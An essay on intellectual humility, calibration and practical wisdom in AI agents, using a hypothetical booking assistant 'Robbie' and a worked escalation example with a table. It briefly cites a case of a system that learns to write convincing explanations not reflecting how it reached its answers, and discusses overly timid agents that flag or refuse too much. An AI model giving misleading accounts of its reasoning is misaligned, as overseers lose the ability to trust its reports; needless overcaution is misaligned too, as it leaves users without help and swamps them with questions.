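Research on intellectual humility describes a virtue that sounds a lot like calibrated doubt. Michael Hannon and Ian James Kidd, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2024), report a common view that humble people are "epistemically calibrated". Such people judge evidence more accurately than others and know better what they don't know. They needn't think little of themselves, and an expert can be humble while standing by her opinion when others disagree. Timid people, by contrast, lack confidence and aren't humble, Hannon and Kidd say. An agent whose designers have given it extra doubt so that it will ask more often is timid in this sense.

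Evidence from outside a track record can also justify humility. Hannon and Kidd discuss an argument by Hrishikesh Joshi about voters in the United States, whose opinions on abortion, climate change, gun control and the minimum wage tend to come as a set, although the issues have little to do with one another. It would be surprising if one side had got all of them right. A voter who notices that she holds the full set should suspect that she absorbed it from her surroundings, and lower her confidence in all of it. An agent could reason similarly about its training. If Robbie learned what guests like from reviews by business travellers, it has grounds to doubt its ideas about what families like before any family has complained.

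Hannon and Kidd note that Whitcomb and colleagues reject the idea that humility is a matter of accurate beliefs about oneself, and there is a good reason to agree with them. A surgeon might know exactly how much more likely she is to slip at the end of a double shift and operate anyway. We wouldn't call her humble. Humility seems to include acting on the knowledge of one's limits.

Hannon and Kidd write about humility in citizens. Arbital applies the word to machines, saying that designers want an agent to have something "analogous to humility or philosophical uncertainty". An agent that merely averages over its uncertainty and takes the best action is closer to the surgeon who knows the odds and carries on.

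Too much humility also has drawbacks. Hannon and Kidd cite the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people with friends across political lines are more tolerant but participate less in politics. They also describe a "quietist" who passes up many chances to act because he can't meet his own high standard for being informed. A household agent this cautious would not clear out a wardrobe when asked to.

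In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates decides that he is wiser than a respected politician only because he doesn't think he knows what he doesn't know. Aristotle expected more of a wise person. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes his remark that a virtuous person sees "what is true in every set of circumstances". Translators usually call his term for the ability to see what a particular situation requires "practical wisdom", and it includes knowing when a situation is beyond one's ability to judge.

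### What judgement adds to calibration

Practical wisdom includes noticing when a case is new and past calibration may no longer be a guide. Suppose Harriet needs a single room for one night, close to a church, at her usual price. The request looks like two hundred earlier work trips, but she is going to a funeral. A stag party in the hotel bar would be a nuisance on a work trip and much worse now. The following month she goes to a conference in a country where Robbie has never booked anything, with a new currency and an unfamiliar alphabet. A program that looked for unusual data would flag the conference and miss the funeral. To see that the funeral is the new case, Robbie has to know what a funeral means to the people attending it.

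An agent's own abilities can also create the new case, as with the assistant whose users came to trust it too much to refuse. In another of Spizzirri's examples, designers train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, and it becomes able to write convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Someone then has to notice that a clear explanation is no longer enough to show how the system reasoned.

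Judgement also means seeing which considerations matter. Robbie might have a calibrated 70% probability that Harriet will approve a booking without knowing that the booking would empty the savings she shares with her partner. The probability is accurate because it matches how often Harriet approves such bookings, and she doesn't think about the savings either. A better assistant would mention them, which might lower the probability that she approves to 40% and improve her decision.

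Caring about the person affects the other two. Someone who is fond of Harriet will wonder about the coat without being told to look for keepsakes, while the con artist searching the same wardrobe will check the pockets. They have the same evidence but notice different things because they have different aims. This is why it is hard to teach an agent to predict people first and add goodwill later, since its aims already affect what it looks for and therefore what it learns.

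### Deciding when to escalate

Many AI agents are designed to hand some decisions to a person, which engineers call escalation. Suppose Robbie makes 1,000 decisions a year for Harriet, of which 50 would do real harm. Using a rough sense of what might upset her, it flags 90% of the harmful decisions but also 20% of the harmless ones, for a total of 45 + 190 = 235 flags.

If Robbie worked alone and dropped every decision it flagged, it would carry out 5 harmful decisions and abandon 190 good ones. If it takes the flagged decisions to Harriet and she always answers correctly, it abandons no good ones but still carries out the same 5 harmful ones. Her answers correct Robbie's false alarms, but they don't affect the decisions it never brings to her, which depend only on Robbie's own values.

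Robbie could flag more. If it becomes cautious enough to catch 98% of the harmful decisions, it might also flag 60% of the harmless ones, for 49 + 570 = 619 questions. Harriet now has to answer nearly two a day, and she starts to skim. Suppose she wrongly approves 2% of the harmful proposals when there are 235 questions and 20% when there are 619:

| Share of harmless decisions flagged | Questions a year | Harmful decisions Robbie never flags | Harmful decisions Harriet approves | Total harmful decisions |
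|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 235 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 60% | 619 | 1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

With these figures, the more cautious Robbie does nearly twice as much harm. Asking more questions doesn't make up for choosing them badly, and to choose them well Robbie has to tell serious matters from trivial ones.

Escalation therefore can't replace an agent's own values. The agent still needs them, mainly to decide when to escalate, but that decision is easier to make and to test than the one it hands over. Robbie has to recognise that the coat might matter, which takes less understanding than knowing whether Harriet should keep it. Designers can hang a few coats with names in the collar among the rest, see which ones Robbie asks about, and check a sample of the decisions it made without asking. Such a test covers only the kinds of keepsake that the designers thought to plant. For other kinds, Harriet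 depends on Robbie understanding why anyone would keep an old coat.
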